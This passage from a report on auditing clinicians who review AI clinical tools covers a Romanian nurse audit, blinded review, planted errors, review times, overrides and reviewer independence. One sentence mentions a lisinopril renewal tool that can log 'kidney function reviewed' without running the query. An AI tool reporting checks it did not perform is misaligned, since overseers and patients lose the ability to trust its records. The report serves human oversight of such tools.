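A Romanian hospital's written procedure required nurses to document how they handled each alert from an AI early-warning system, which scores inpatients for signs of deterioration. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 87 of these nurses on 16 wards. For each nurse, two auditors used five criteria to review ten randomly chosen interactions with the system from December 2025 to February 2026.

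| Criterion | Nurses who met it |
|---|---|
| Documented that a person verified the output before acting on it | 74 (85.1%) |
| Recorded the tool's identifier and software version | 66 (75.9%) |
| Noted that the patient or a proxy knew AI had contributed to the decision, where required | 70 (80.5%) |
| Reported implausible output through the incident system | 64 (73.6%) |
| Sent no identifiable patient data to an unapproved AI tool, as far as monitoring could detect | 81 (93.1%) |
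| All five, in all ten interactions | 44 (50.6%) |

The result looks better when counted by interaction, with 661 of 870 (76.0%) meeting every criterion that applied. If failures had been spread evenly, only about 6% of nurses would have had ten interactions without a failure. More did, so some nurses accounted for far more failures than others. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the six nurses who sent data to an unapproved tool automatically failed all ten interactions. A hospital auditing its reviewers should therefore look at each reviewer's results as well as the average.

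The fourth criterion comes closest to testing whether nurses noticed bad outputs. It covered alerts for patients whose vital signs were all normal, and outputs that the nurse's own note described as inconsistent with the patient's condition. Twenty-six nurses passed only because they had no such outputs. Of the 61 who had at least one, 38 (62%) reported them all. The others may have missed a problem, or noticed it without reporting it.

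The audit measured whether nurses documented the procedure, which doesn't prove that they did the check. A nurse can write "output verified" without looking at the patient, just as the lisinopril tool can write "kidney function reviewed" without running a query. A nurse can also check carefully and forget to record it. An auditor could get better evidence by looking for a new set of vital signs between the alert and the note.

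Of the nurses trained in AI governance, 70.3% met the full standard, compared with 36.0% of the others. But the trained nurses also had higher qualifications and more favourable attitudes to AI, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Tănase and colleagues weighted the groups to make them more alike. Nurses who scored higher on a test of the rules did much better in the audit, which is partly to be expected because the test and the audit criteria came from the same documents.

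The audit took about 45 minutes per nurse, or four and a half minutes per interaction, which comes to about 65 hours for 87 nurses. It does not show whether the nurses looked at their patients.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The most direct way to limit deference is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the tool's recommendation. For a lisinopril renewal, she would read the request, the patient's record and the protocol, then enter "renew" or "escalate" with a reason. The system must keep this first answer even if she changes it after seeing the recommendation.

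Some evidence supports this order. According to Columbia DBMI's account, physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, especially if it came with an explanation. Deciding first does not fully prevent this, though. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered before seeing the model's advice, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted.

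In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a customised GPT as either a first or a second opinion. Those who saw the GPT's opinion first scored 3.0 percentage points higher than those who saw it second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups scored higher than clinicians without AI. This is compatible with the case for blinded review in an audit, because good advice can raise overall accuracy even while reviewers miss more of the bad advice.

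A hospital can also use blinded review to estimate how much its ordinary reviewers defer to the tool. It would randomly assign some cases to blinded review and the rest to ordinary review, then compare the agreement rates. If reviewers agree with the tool in 85% of blinded cases and 91% of the others, the tool's advice has probably influenced them. Detecting that gap reliably takes about 460 cases of each kind. At five minutes each, the blinded reviews alone would take about 38 hours, so most hospitals could do this only for a sample.

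Advice can also correct a reviewer's mistake, so the gap is not purely deference. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the model's advice and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Someone else therefore has to judge cases where a reviewer changes her mind. A blinded reviewer may also give a careless first answer because she knows she can revise it.

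### Planting errors

A hospital can adapt the experiments with wrong advice to test its own reviewers. It inserts a few recommendations with known errors into the review queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. One such recommendation might be a renewal for an invented patient whose last potassium result is 14 months old.

Auditors can use the catch rate to estimate how many real failures there are, including those reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers find nine real failures in 1,000 cases and catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If real failures are as hard to spot as planted ones, there are about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real failures. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so there could be between about 12 and 23 real failures.

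The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An absurd dose is easy to catch, and reviewers may learn to recognise invented patients. A reviewer who sees only the tool's note cannot catch a missing laboratory query, so failing to catch one is the fault of the review screen, not the reviewer. The hospital also has to pay for the extra reviews and take the same precautions as for unannounced tests of the tool.

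Reviewers should learn promptly which errors they missed, and experience of the tool's mistakes may not be enough to teach them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The physicians struggled to learn that all the patients were equally sensitive, even though they received feedback that could have shown them this.

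A warning beside the advice may also help. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The extra models cost money to run, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a reviewer less careful. In an audit, reviewers should judge the case before they see the light.

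### Time spent on each case

The review system can easily record how long each case was open. A physician who approves 250 renewals in an hour spends about 14 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read the medication list and the log. But a quick review may still be competent, since an experienced pharmacist might need only half a minute if the screen shows the dose, the dated blood results, the patient's answer about pregnancy and the drug interactions together.

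Trials give little support for using time alone to measure how carefully someone works. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without one averaged 565 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later trial cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 took longer and scored higher.

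Long review times can mislead too, since a case may stay open while the physician answers the telephone. If a hospital sets a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by waiting. The hospital would do better to give cases with very short times a second review, and to check whether the fastest reviewers also miss more planted errors.

### Reasons for overriding the tool

Override records show where clinicians and the tool disagree, but a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who were wrong at first rejected correct advice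 in 36% of decisions.

An independent reviewer should therefore read samples of both overrides and acceptances. If she reads only the overrides, she will miss the dangerous renewals that a colleague accepted without proper scrutiny. Unedited records are also hard to interpret. The Kenyan clinicians left 62% of records unmodified, and they may have considered the advice and rejected it, or never read it.

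The review form can encourage physicians to defer to the tool. If a physician can accept a renewal with one click but must type a reason to reject it, a busy physician has an incentive to accept. One remedy is to ask for a short entry either way, such as the value and date of the potassium result the physician relied on, which a program can check against the laboratory system. This adds a few seconds to each case and works only if the tool's note doesn't already show the number for the physician to copy.

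### Rotation and who pays the reviewers

Rotating reviewers limits the effect of one lenient or strict person and gives a hospital several people to compare. It may also reduce the trust that builds when a tool has been right many times in a row, which Dratsch and colleagues created deliberately with their ten correct suggestions. But their experiment did not test rotation, and bringing in less experienced staff could increase deference to the tool. Each new reviewer also needs training. If the agreement rate changes after a rotation, the hospital won't know whether the tool or the standard of review has changed unless all reviewers also judge a common set of cases.

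Reviewers who work for the vendor, such as Doctronic's physicians in Utah, have an additional reason to agree with the tool. A hospital can instead use its own clinicians or those of another institution, and a regulator can choose the reviewers itself and charge the vendor a fee. The Romanian audit used a nurse from the hospital's quality department and another from a university, and neither worked for the system's supplier.

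Independent reviewers cost more if the vendor no longer pays for them, and they may need time to learn the local protocol and record system. Independence also doesn't prevent automation bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were not reviewing their employer's product, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. An outside physician who earns a fixed fee per case also has a reason to hurry. A regulator could pay by the hour and plant errors in each batch to get some measure of how well the reviewers catch mistakes.
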